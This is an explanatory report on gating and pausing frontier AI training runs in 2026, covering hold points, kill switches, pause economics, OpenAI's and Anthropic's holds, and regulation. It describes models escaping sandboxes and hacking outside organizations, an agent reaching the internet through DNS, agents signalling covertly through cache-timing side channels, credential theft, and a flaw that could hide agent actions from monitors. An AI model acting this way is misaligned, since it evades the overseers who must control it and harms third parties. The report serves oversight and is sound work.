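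A stop order therefore has to cover the files and every use of the model as well as the training. In August 2026, when OpenAI thought Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, it paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and it strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

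### Hold points during a run

At a hold point, staff compare the run with its forecast, recheck the cluster's security and test a checkpoint. The run continues only with fresh approval. METR lists similar measures among common company policies, including testing schedules that may cover tests during training, and commitments to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready.

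For the hypothetical pretraining run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer might set hold points at 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The example cluster would reach these points on about days 3, 9, 29 and 58. The early ones are close together because mistakes in the method tend to show up early and take few resources to correct then.

Tests on a half-trained model tend to understate what it will be able to do. Its weights are still changing substantially, and it has had little training in following instructions, so it may fail a task it is nearly able to complete. Evaluators can give a copy some brief extra training before they test it. They also need a safety margin because, according to *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, anyone setting a threshold has to assume that other people will get more out of a model than its testers did. At a hold point, the margin must also cover whatever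 the model will learn before the next hold point.

The run doesn't always have to pause during the tests. At $2 per chip per hour, the 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so leaving them idle for three days of testing would cost $14.4 million. The team could instead let the run continue and discard the three days' work if the checkpoint failed. With a 5% chance of failure, the expected waste would be $720,000.

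Letting a pretraining run continue during evaluation is usually a good tradeoff because the model takes no actions, although stronger weights will exist for a few days before anyone has approved them. An RL run should stop at its hold points, or at least continue without tools, because the model would otherwise keep acting with tools before evaluators knew whether that was safe.

### Approval that lapses and approval that stands

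A developer has to decide whether a run continues when nobody responds. Approval can lapse on a set date or after a set amount of compute, so that the run stops unless someone renews it. Alternatively, approval can stand until somebody objects.

Standing approval takes less work and suits conditions that change only when a person changes them. A network configuration that passed its test on Monday is probably still sound on Friday if nobody has changed it. The weakness of standing approval is that someone has to interrupt an expensive run and justify doing so. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position before the Challenger launch.

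Approval that expires unless renewed suits evidence that goes out of date on its own, such as tests of a model that is still learning. In the earlier launch package, the evidence about the model's behavior expired after every 10^25 FLOP, or roughly every three days, so a 29-day run would need nine renewals. A one-day delay in signing any of them would leave the cluster idle at a cost of $4.8 million, and managers would soon ask signers to approve renewals before they had finished reading the evidence.

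Staff can reduce the burden of renewals by testing each checkpoint before the current approval expires and by lengthening the interval after each clean result. With intervals of 3, 6 and 12 days, the same run would need only three renewals. The interval should return to three days if the team adds a tool or if the model's scores rise faster than forecast, because earlier results are then weaker evidence about the current model.

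### Alert deadlines and automatic pauses

Hold points spaced days apart are too slow to stop a model that is breaking out of its sandbox. OpenAI set a much shorter deadline in August 2026. Its monitoring system is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the activity looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

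This rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. But staff still had to carry out the pause, and on September 20 they were slow to do so. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), an agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff stopped the run only after two and a half hours.

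NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that the run "did not stop automatically as expected," which left staff unsure whether to stop it. They may have assumed the problem was minor because the run had not stopped automatically. If so, they made much the same mistake as the operators at the Summer reactor.

Eight days later, OpenAI's guidelines called for an automatic pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes an alert that notifies a person on call and can pause the affected run. In 卜's account, the pause takes effect when nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. This protects against a sleeping engineer or a lost message, but it would not have helped on September 20, when a person responded within minutes. By November, OpenAI had added a stop that its monitors trigger, without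 waiting for a person, when they detect that a model has reached the internet.

| Rule | If nobody responds | If someone responds but can't decide |
|---|---|---|
| August: staff pause unless they can show that the alert is false | The run continues until someone pauses it | Staff should pause after 30 minutes |
| September: automatic pause if nobody acknowledges the alert | The run pauses | The automatic pause doesn't apply |
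| November: automatic stop when a model reaches the internet | The run stops | The run stops |

A developer could combine the first two rules by having the software pause the run after 30 minutes unless someone has cleared the alert and given a written reason. Acknowledging the alert would not be enough.

Automatic pauses make false alarms expensive. In the earlier monitoring example, about 100 false alarms reached staff during the run. If each one halted the whole cluster for half an hour, the run would lose 50 hours, worth $10 million. If the software could pause only the affected hundredth of the cluster, the loss would be $100,000. Engineers will also hesitate less to stop a small part of the run than to stop all of it.

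If the invented RL run spent all its 29 days generating attempts, the chips would cost about $139 million. Monitoring at OpenAI's estimate of roughly 20% would add about $28 million, less than the cost of leaving the cluster idle for a week. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for the monitoring. OpenAI didn't say what share of its total compute it monitors, so outsiders can't work out how much it spends on monitoring.

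### A stop within 35 seconds

After the September failure, OpenAI needed a stop that did not depend on the software of each run. In November it announced Control Room, a central service that can cut off a research job's access to models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. When a researcher starts a job, its code requests a unique ID from Control Room. A job in which the model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.
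2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has authorization.
4. If a monitor or a researcher has ended the job, the engine refuses the request.

OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because research code varies from team to team and changes often, while a few standard programs run the models. The automatic shutdown at the Summer reactor had a similar advantage, since it did not depend on the operators' prediction. If the Control Room service breaks down, the engines deny every request.

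An instruction can take up to 35 seconds to take effect, because the system briefly stores earlier authorizations to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. An agent writing 50 tokens a second can produce 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, enough for several commands, and could produce 450,000 in two and a half hours. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together on a mathematical problem. At the same speed, that many agents would produce 17.5 million tokens in 35 seconds.

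CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction. They don't include the time monitors take to notice a problem and people take to decide, which could be an hour under the August rule. OpenAI has published no independent tests of the system and no figures on how often it has used it or how many stops were false alarms.

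The research process may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a program the model had already launched could finish unless staff also froze the sandbox. Pretraining generates no output for Control Room to block, so engineers would have to stop a pretraining job in the ordinary way.

Under this design, a job keeps its authorization until someone withdraws it. But because the engines recheck it every few seconds, OpenAI could add an expiry date to each authorization with little new engineering. If the evidence for a safety case expired on March 15, the engines could refuse the job's requests on March 16 without anyone having to make the difficult decision to stop the run.

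### When a new finding undermines the safety case

The evidence can fail even though nothing about the run has changed, for example when a tester discovers that the sandbox software has always had a flaw. OpenAI's guidelines cover this with a plan to pause all affected runs as soon as someone finds a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability.

To carry out such a plan, the company has to know which runs depend on which evidence. Suppose 12 runs download software packages through the same internal service, and a tester finds that a model could use the service to reach the internet. Without a list that links the service to all 12 safety cases, staff will pause the run in which the tester found the flaw and forget the other 11. Control Room's link between jobs and safety cases could supply part of this list.

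A strict version of this rule would stop runs too often. If OpenAI had to pause every run whenever it found a flaw in its own containment, it would soon start testing less. A developer could instead pause all affected runs when a flaw opens the outermost layer or several layers at once. For a flaw in one inner layer, staff could set a short deadline for the repair and test that the remaining layers still hold.

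The person who finds a serious flaw may also hesitate to report it, because the report could idle several clusters and delay colleagues' work by weeks. The developer can make reporting easier by having someone else decide whether to pause the run and by thanking the finder even when the alarm proves false.

### What a pause costs

Leaving the example cluster idle for two weeks would cost $67 million, at $4.8 million a day. The whole 90-day run would cost $432 million. Suppose that on day 60, after spending $288 million, the company learns of a weakness in its containment. It estimates that continuing carries a 10% chance of an accident causing $1 billion in damage, and that two weeks of repairs would reduce the chance to 1%.

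Continuing has an expected accident cost of $100 million. Pausing costs $67 million for the chips plus an expected $10 million for the remaining risk, or $77 million in total, so the company should pause. The $288 million doesn't count because the company can't get it back either way. The answer would be the same if the weakness had been found on day 2.

Past spending matters indirectly, because a run that is two-thirds complete needs only another $144 million to finish, which makes finishing a better investment than starting again. The money already spent doesn't make the accident less likely or the repairs more expensive.

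People still count past spending when deciding whether to stop a run. A manager who approved the run may fear that a halt will look like an admission of error. An idle cluster is also visibly wasteful, and an accident that might never happen is easy to discount. Pressure builds toward the end, when customers and investors may already know about the model. To resist these pressures, a developer can set the stopping rules before launch and budget for pauses. A 10% reserve on a 90-day schedule is nine days, worth $43 million, so a manager can pause for a week without overrunning.

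A pause costs much less if the cluster does other useful work in the meantime, because the company has then mostly changed the order of its jobs. If that work is worth three-quarters of what the chips cost, a two-week pause costs about $17 million instead of $67 million. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during OpenAI's August hold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

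The substitute work must not have the same problem. If a cluster's containment is weak, another RL run there would be just as exposed, but pretraining or data processing without tools might be fine. In August, OpenAI wrote that a significant number of Astra jobs would stay paused until it could move them to stronger environments. It also acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research."

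If releasing the model two weeks late also loses $20 million in profit, the pause in the example costs $47 million with substitute work on the cluster and $97 million without it, nearly as much as the $100 million expected loss from continuing. These figures apply if the company bears all the damage from an accident. If it would pay only $300 million of the $1 billion and the victims would bear the rest, its own expected loss from continuing would be $30 million. A pause would then cost it about $40 million even with substitute work, so a company that considered only its own losses would continue.

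Delay hurts a developer more when its rivals don't pause. In December 2026 OpenAI proposed common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Such thresholds would act as hold points for the whole industry. The proposal leaves open where the first threshold should be and how a developer would pass it.

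### Deciding to resume

The people who can refuse a launch should also decide on a restart, and they need to know what must happen first. The Next Web reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety bar instead of waiting out a fixed delay. A fixed pause can end before staff have repaired anything, or it can keep a sound run idle. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment would determine how long the effort lasted.

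Staff can restart paused work in stages. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each job before letting it resume, and some jobs needed further changes first. When it moved jobs to its more secure environments, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. This was sensible because the company needed the results of that work to decide about the rest.

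Before a restart, the team should be able to explain what happened. In its guidelines, OpenAI asks researchers to look in the training for the cause of serious misbehavior. They might remove one part of the training and see whether the behavior disappears, or run the model through the same situation many times to see how often it misbehaves. These experiments require the checkpoints from before and after the problem began. Staff also need to show that nobody altered the saved model during the pause, for example by recording the file's digital fingerprint when they stop the run and checking that it still matches before they resume.

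### A fault that set off no alarm

Pauses and alerts depend on somebody noticing a problem. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought during the RL training of several GPT-5 models, although its policy forbids grading a model's reasoning. The fault affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. It did not affect GPT-5.5. SDPnoticias' *OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos*, a Mexican news report, lists three kinds of error:

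- Some graders rewarded the usefulness of everything the model wrote on the way to an answer, including its reasoning. This affected less than 0.6% of samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and less than 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini.
- Others penalized unnecessary requests for the user's confirmation, in the Instant models and GPT-5.3 mini.
- A third group penalized the model when it fell for a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model reads. This affected less than 0.3% of samples, in the Instant models from GPT-5.2 onward and GPT-5.3 mini.

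OpenAI measured the effects after building an automated detector that searches the reward software for text from the chain of thought. By then it had released several generations of models trained with the fault. A hold point based only on the model's loss, test scores and alerts would probably have let all these runs continue, because the fault lay in the training process and the models did nothing alarming.

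The launch package described earlier includes a search of 10,000 recorded grader inputs for reasoning text, which might have caught this problem. If 0.3% of the inputs contained such text, the search would find about 30 cases. If only 0.01% did, it would find one on average and have a 37% chance of finding none. Staff have to repeat the search whenever they change the graders, because a search on launch day would miss a grader added in the second week.

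OpenAI concluded from its tests that the fault had not significantly reduced its ability to monitor the models. This is plausible, since the affected shares were small, but it is the company's own assessment, and a small loss could be hard to detect. Pausing could not have repaired the models. To remove the effect completely, OpenAI would have had to retrain from checkpoints saved before the fault. It instead corrected the graders and extended the detector.

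The detector uses pattern matching, so it works when the software copies the reasoning word for word but could miss a summary of the reasoning that another program passed to the grader. Staff could find such a leak by scoring pairs of attempts in which the model's actions are identical and only its reasoning differs. If the scores differ by more than the grader's usual variation, the reasoning is reaching the grader, and the run should stop until staff find out how.

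## Training runs held back at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Managers at OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026, but neither company was applying a launch gate with conditions it had published in advance. OpenAI acted after its models had reached systems they were not supposed to access, whereas Anthropic says it delayed its largest run before anything had gone wrong.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

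At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back this commitment when it rewrote the policy in February. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

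The argument has some force because a pause by one company delays a dangerous ability only until the next company develops it, and a developer that falls far behind has less money for safety research and less influence over its rivals.

But with the condition about a lead, Anthropic gave up most of its obligation to hold back runs after February, though it could still choose to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, the policy would almost never call for a pause. If it is, Anthropic would still have to estimate how good its rivals' unreleased models are without seeing them.

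### OpenAI's summer pause

In July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune, they also attacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named. OpenAI then stopped RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It announced the pause on August 18, after it had ended, and gave no start or end date.

In the announcement, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down: the July attack and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It had disclosed the second reason on August 7, when it also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment."

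OpenAI may also have paused to keep staff. Its head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have gone if OpenAI had not paused.

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. It first wanted more evidence of alignment from its smaller runs, but it did not publish a score or test result that would be enough. On September 1, OpenAI disclosed that it had restarted the run on August 28 with new safety and security requirements, and that it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

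OpenAI published some of its evidence, including Astra's clean record in the simulated cyber test, but outsiders could not tell which result would have kept the run on hold. They also could not tell whether the run had started before the hold, since OpenAI called it "planned" in August but said in September that it had "restarted" the run. If the run had already begun, OpenAI would have had a partly trained model to guard during the hold.

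Neither post names who ordered or lifted the hold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework restricts development at the Critical level, but OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical only on September 1, four days after the restart. It had applied its strictest security rules to Astra in the meantime. The framework influenced how OpenAI treated the model, but the restart looks like a management decision.

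An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra's release was delayed by "a certain number of weeks," partly because of the pause and partly because the company spent extra time on safety.

### Anthropic says it needs no pause

On August 14, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published a 186-page report and said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Axios called the contrast with OpenAI a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

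After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had hacked three outside organizations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It later reported a fourth case. Anthropic said an error during cybersecurity tests with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the instructions called for no web access. On this account, people had left the sandbox open and the models did not break out of it.

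That explains the containment but not what the models did with the access. In one case described in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, an early version of a model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to become an administrator on another organization's system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal data. The sessions in the four cases lasted 10 to 34 hours, so monitoring also failed to end them quickly. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had tried to evade human oversight or coordinate with one another.

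Anthropic responded by suspending some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and pausing its riskier RL environments. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it described the RL pause as several weeks long. Anthropic was therefore holding back part of its training at around the time it argued that its most capable models did not need a pause. The two positions are compatible, since stopping certain tasks is a much smaller step than stopping a model's training, but the companies differed less than the headlines suggested.

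### The September pause and the October restart

OpenAI's second pause began 23 days after it restarted its large run. On September 20, during a training run, a research model exploited a configuration error that gave it limited internet access.

This bears on the rule OpenAI set in August that no single compromise should open a path to the internet. The company had only "started implementing" its new controls by then. A configuration mistake is also a different kind of failure from a break-in, since engineers could have built every barrier as planned and still left one open by accident.

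OpenAI stopped much more this time, pausing RL training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days. During the pause, it published its September guidelines on evidence for training runs.

Before the restart, OpenAI had its own AI agents attack its containment, and some of the weaknesses they found offered a path to the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it patched the software, tightened the network restrictions and improved its monitoring. OpenAI resumed training and internal use on October 1.

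Agents on supposedly separate tasks also found a way to communicate. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that they manipulated data in a processor's cache, the small, fast memory that programs on one chip may share, and measured how long the data took to load. One agent can send a message by changing what is in the cache, and another can read it by timing its own requests. Blocking network traffic would not stop this, since the messages don't travel over the network. OpenAI's monitoring now also checks for models that try to collaborate.

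A flaw that the agents found in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, shows how hard it is to certify a training environment. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they had not released a new version. The agents found the flaw by attacking the system, whereas a reviewer who checked that the cluster ran the latest released software would have found nothing wrong.

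OpenAI's testing was serious, but it was quick and done without outsiders. A US Department of Energy review normally takes three weeks and uses reviewers from outside the facility's management. At OpenAI, the people who wanted to resume training also judged whether the repairs were good enough.

Outside evaluators provided a partial but badly timed check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on October 22, METR and Redwood Research described vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

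OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, about three weeks after it happened. It has kept frontier training offline since then. It plans to allow broader internet access once its safeguards improve enough, but Engadget points out that OpenAI has not said what improvement it would require.

### Anthropic delays its next pretraining run

Anthropic first disclosed its largest hold in the prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26. Under risk factors, it reported that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft of its model weights and other intellectual property. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue growth.

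On November 30, 11 days after the shares began trading, Amodei gave a fuller account in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI development. He disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided that training its next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment than it had. He denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

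Reports of the prospectus mention only theft as a reason for the hold, whereas Amodei also named alignment. Theft protection is easier to finish and test, because staff can count the copies of the weights and attack the defenses. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a model that does not exist yet will be well aligned. Anthropic may have added the alignment work after October, or left it out of the risk factors because theft was simpler to explain to investors.

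Whether pretraining begins in January depends on progress in that work. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would postpone it again if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). But no one outside the company knows what Anthropic must achieve by January, so outsiders could not tell whether a January start meant it had met the standard, or how far short it was if it delayed again.

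Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment projects. They make up roughly 2% of Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, but a larger share of the teams they left, which develop its frontier models.

Amodei argues that companies need to go slowly enough to steer AI development, but he still opposes stopping it. He wrote in the essay that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable," because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

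He also thinks a company can influence its rivals by example, which he calls a "Race to the Top." He says that when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies take more interest in the practice. If this is right, a public delay may do more good than a private one. The belief also gives Anthropic a reason to publicize its restraint, whether or not it gave up much by holding back.

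Anthropic's leaders can make these decisions with little outside interference. Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders jointly control one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to choose most of the board, but the founders and employees together can overrule it.

Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down what Anthropic would give up for safety. As he reads it, the company will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but expects the rest of its plan for slowing the frontier to apply to the whole industry. Anthropic told investors that its business depends on "closing the loop," which he interprets as using AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company that believes this will find it hard to extend a delay repeatedly while competitors keep going.

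### A 14-day wait before a model helps build its successor

In the same essay, Amodei announced an experiment on that loop. After Anthropic trains a model that "advances the frontier," it will wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a programmer who works with AI coding agents, notes that alignment, security and safety work are exempt.

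The wait is a gate between one model and the next. Without it, a company could review every training run carefully and still let a new model write the code, design the tasks and choose the data for its successor before anyone understood how the new model behaves. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step toward the much longer ones he wants the law to require.

The 14-day wait would slow research very little, because staff could keep using the previous model. Suppose that Anthropic trains a new model every 90 days and that each lets staff work 20% faster than the one before. Without the wait, staff would do the equivalent of 108 days' work at the old pace in each cycle. With it, they would work 14 days at the old pace and 76 at the new one, equivalent to about 105 days, a loss of less than 3%.

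The wait could therefore be useful mainly as time for checks, and 14 days is short for that. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, studying how quickly the company's models are improving. It estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was growing about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that around 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. These estimates support the reason for the wait, although METR called the evidence from Anthropic's staff very hard to interpret.

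A fixed wait can also end before the checks are complete, a weakness Helen Toner identified in fixed pauses. A developer could fix this by ending the wait only when a named person signs for the results.

The exemption is harder to enforce. If researchers use the new model during the 14 days to write graders that catch cheating, that is safety work, but better graders also give the successor a cleaner signal to learn from and may make it more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company draws this line itself. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could judge it. According to the newsletter, he does not say that anyone will check the 14 days or keep and publish a log of which jobs used the model. Such a log would take little effort to keep, and a system like OpenAI's Control Room could enforce the wait by blocking any job not on an exempt list from using the model.

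### What rivals did in the meantime

Axios reported that by August every frontier company had adopted the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter on it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic, however, announced holds on large training runs. Google had a similar reason to consider a hold. In May, its Gemini models hacked into three companies during a test of the models' cyber abilities, guessing passwords in one case and finding credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this only on September 18, after an inquiry by *The Wall Street Journal*, according to KTVU. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave it internet access.

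Google announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on September 30, ten days into OpenAI's second pause. It restricted access to the model at first, as Business Today reported in October. Mowshowitz noted after Anthropic published its prospectus that Argon was still in its evaluation period. Google was cautious about releasing the model, but it is not publicly known to have held back any training on safety grounds.

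This gives some support to the reasoning behind Anthropic's February rewrite, because at least one strong competitor did not pause, but it does not show that the pauses were useless or ruinous. OpenAI released Astra in September despite its first pause, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale after telling investors about the delay.

How much each company lost by slowing down also depended on what the other was doing. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the pretraining delay, Roger Dearnaley wrote that OpenAI had slowed down by about the same amount over the autumn because of its own safety problems. If so, Anthropic lost less ground to its closest competitor than the six-week delay suggests.

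### Whether outsiders could check

The companies decided when to disclose each hold, and OpenAI told the public about every restart after it had happened.

| Hold | Start | End | Hold disclosed | Restart disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's RL training on models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later | August 18 | August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | By August 18 | August 28 | August 18 | September 1 |
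| OpenAI's frontier RL training and internal use | September 20 | October 1 | Late September | October 23 |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Planned start in November | January, if ready | October 26 | Not yet restarted |

Nobody outside could have objected to a restart in time to affect it. Outsiders also couldn't confirm the dates by watching the data centers, because a cluster that switches from training to serving customers keeps drawing power.

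Anthropic's dates are especially imprecise. A move "from November to January" could mean a delay of up to 13 weeks, from November 1 to January 31, and the stated minimum is six. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough.

The newsletter's other evidence is timing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down, and two more models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading. It told investors that the delay was a risk, then told everyone else that it was leadership on safety. Its shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out. The author concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day and admits having no proof that anyone timed the announcements.

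The release dates are weak evidence against the delay. A model that Anthropic released on November 9 had already finished pretraining, so holding back a run due to start in November could not have made it late. Any effect on products would appear in 2027. By the same reasoning, Anthropic had not yet lost any sales to the delay when Amodei announced it.

Archimedes, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, raised the possibility that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation and planned to spend the following weeks on RL anyway. The formal delay would then barely slow Anthropic's work, since the chips would have other useful work. Anthropic has published nothing that rules this out.

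The strongest reason to think Anthropic did change its plans is its prospectus, because American securities law allows investors to sue over a materially false statement in one. Tech Trenches, though otherwise scathing, infers from this that Anthropic moved something. Anthropic was a listed company by the time Amodei published his essay, so the rules against misleading investors applied to the essay as well.

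Staff are another safeguard, since more than 100 people changed jobs and many of their colleagues must know whether pretraining was scheduled for November. Jacob Young, another LessWrong commenter, expects that someone would blow the whistle if the company used the announcement as cover for racing ahead. This is plausible because employees in the industry have already shown reporters internal warnings about safety, though people with valuable shares have reason to keep quiet.

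Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months by doing so. He considers six weeks very substantial when companies are so close together. The idle chips would be a minor expense, since leaving the earlier example cluster unused for six weeks would cost about $202 million, slightly more than Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter. The delay would do serious harm only if Anthropic lost customers or its position in the race, and neither is easy to measure.

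Anthropic probably told the truth about moving the run, because lying would expose it to legal liability and a leak could reveal the lie. These risks are much weaker evidence that the delay will achieve its purpose. A shareholder could not easily sue over inadequate alignment work in January, because Anthropic never published the standard that work had to meet. OpenAI's August hold appears to have been genuine, but a model still reached the internet within a month of the restart.

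According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in the essay that nobody should rely entirely on big technology companies to regulate themselves. He was arguing for legislation, but the warning also applies to a delay that Anthropic sets, judges and ends.

Embedded evaluators could check the January start without new technology. With access like an employee's, they could compare the original schedule with the cluster's job records, read the standard managers set for security and alignment, and see what evidence the company had when the run began. Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. It is less certain what they could tell the public, because in the METR study Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

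## What governments can require before a run starts

Anthropic alone will decide in January whether its security and alignment are good enough to begin pretraining. A government could take part in such a decision, because it can demand documents, order a company to stop and punish one that refuses. So far, lawmakers have mostly applied the milder powers to training and reserved the stronger ones for model releases.

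### Four levels of control

A government can control the start of a run in four ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

- Notice: the company must tell officials about a planned run. They learn of it but can't prevent it.
- A binding policy: the company must publish a safety policy and follow it. Officials can punish a breach, but the company chooses most of what the policy contains.
- A power to halt: officials can order the company to stop a run or not to start it. The run is lawful until they act.
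- A license: the run is unlawful until officials approve it. If they do nothing, it can't begin.

The last two differ in who bears the burden of proof. An agency that can only halt runs has to find a problem and justify its order, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger was unsafe to launch. Under a license, the company has to persuade the agency to allow the run.

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, nobody in the United States may own or operate a commercial nuclear reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The people who run the controls also need individual licenses. The American Nuclear Society's *On moving fast and breaking things* points out that the Department of Energy, which clears the test reactors described earlier, has no authority to license commercial ones. The NRC licensed Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia in February 2012, but the plant's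 operator could not load fuel until the agency found that the finished plant met the license's acceptance criteria. The NRC made that finding in August 2022, and the reactor first went critical in March 2023.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a license for a training run.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Before a large run starts | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
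| EU AI Act | In force | Notice to the European Commission | Risk assessment; the Commission can keep the model off the market |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published policy, including security for the weights | Published report on the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Similar to California | Similar to California |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked in 2025 | Report on planned training | Report on safety tests |
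| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Security, a means of shutdown and a safety protocol | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| Amodei's outline | Proposed | Risk assessment; an agency could block the run | Testing; an agency could block release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Proposed | A pause, then federal review | Federal approval |

### Notice of a planned run

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk," meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market or society. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses such risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that the model will pass it.

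The example run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is 30 times the threshold. Its developer would normally know this months ahead, when it reserved the chips, and the Commission expects companies, in its guidelines, to estimate the compute before pretraining begins. If managers instead settled the size of the run only the day before launch and sent the notice on the last permitted day, the run would already be 13 days old, and the example cluster would have passed 10^25 FLOP on day 3. In either case, the company can start without waiting for an answer.

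The Act also exempts "research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. A company that trained a model only for its own use might therefore never have to notify anyone, even though internal use is one of the main hazards of a new model.

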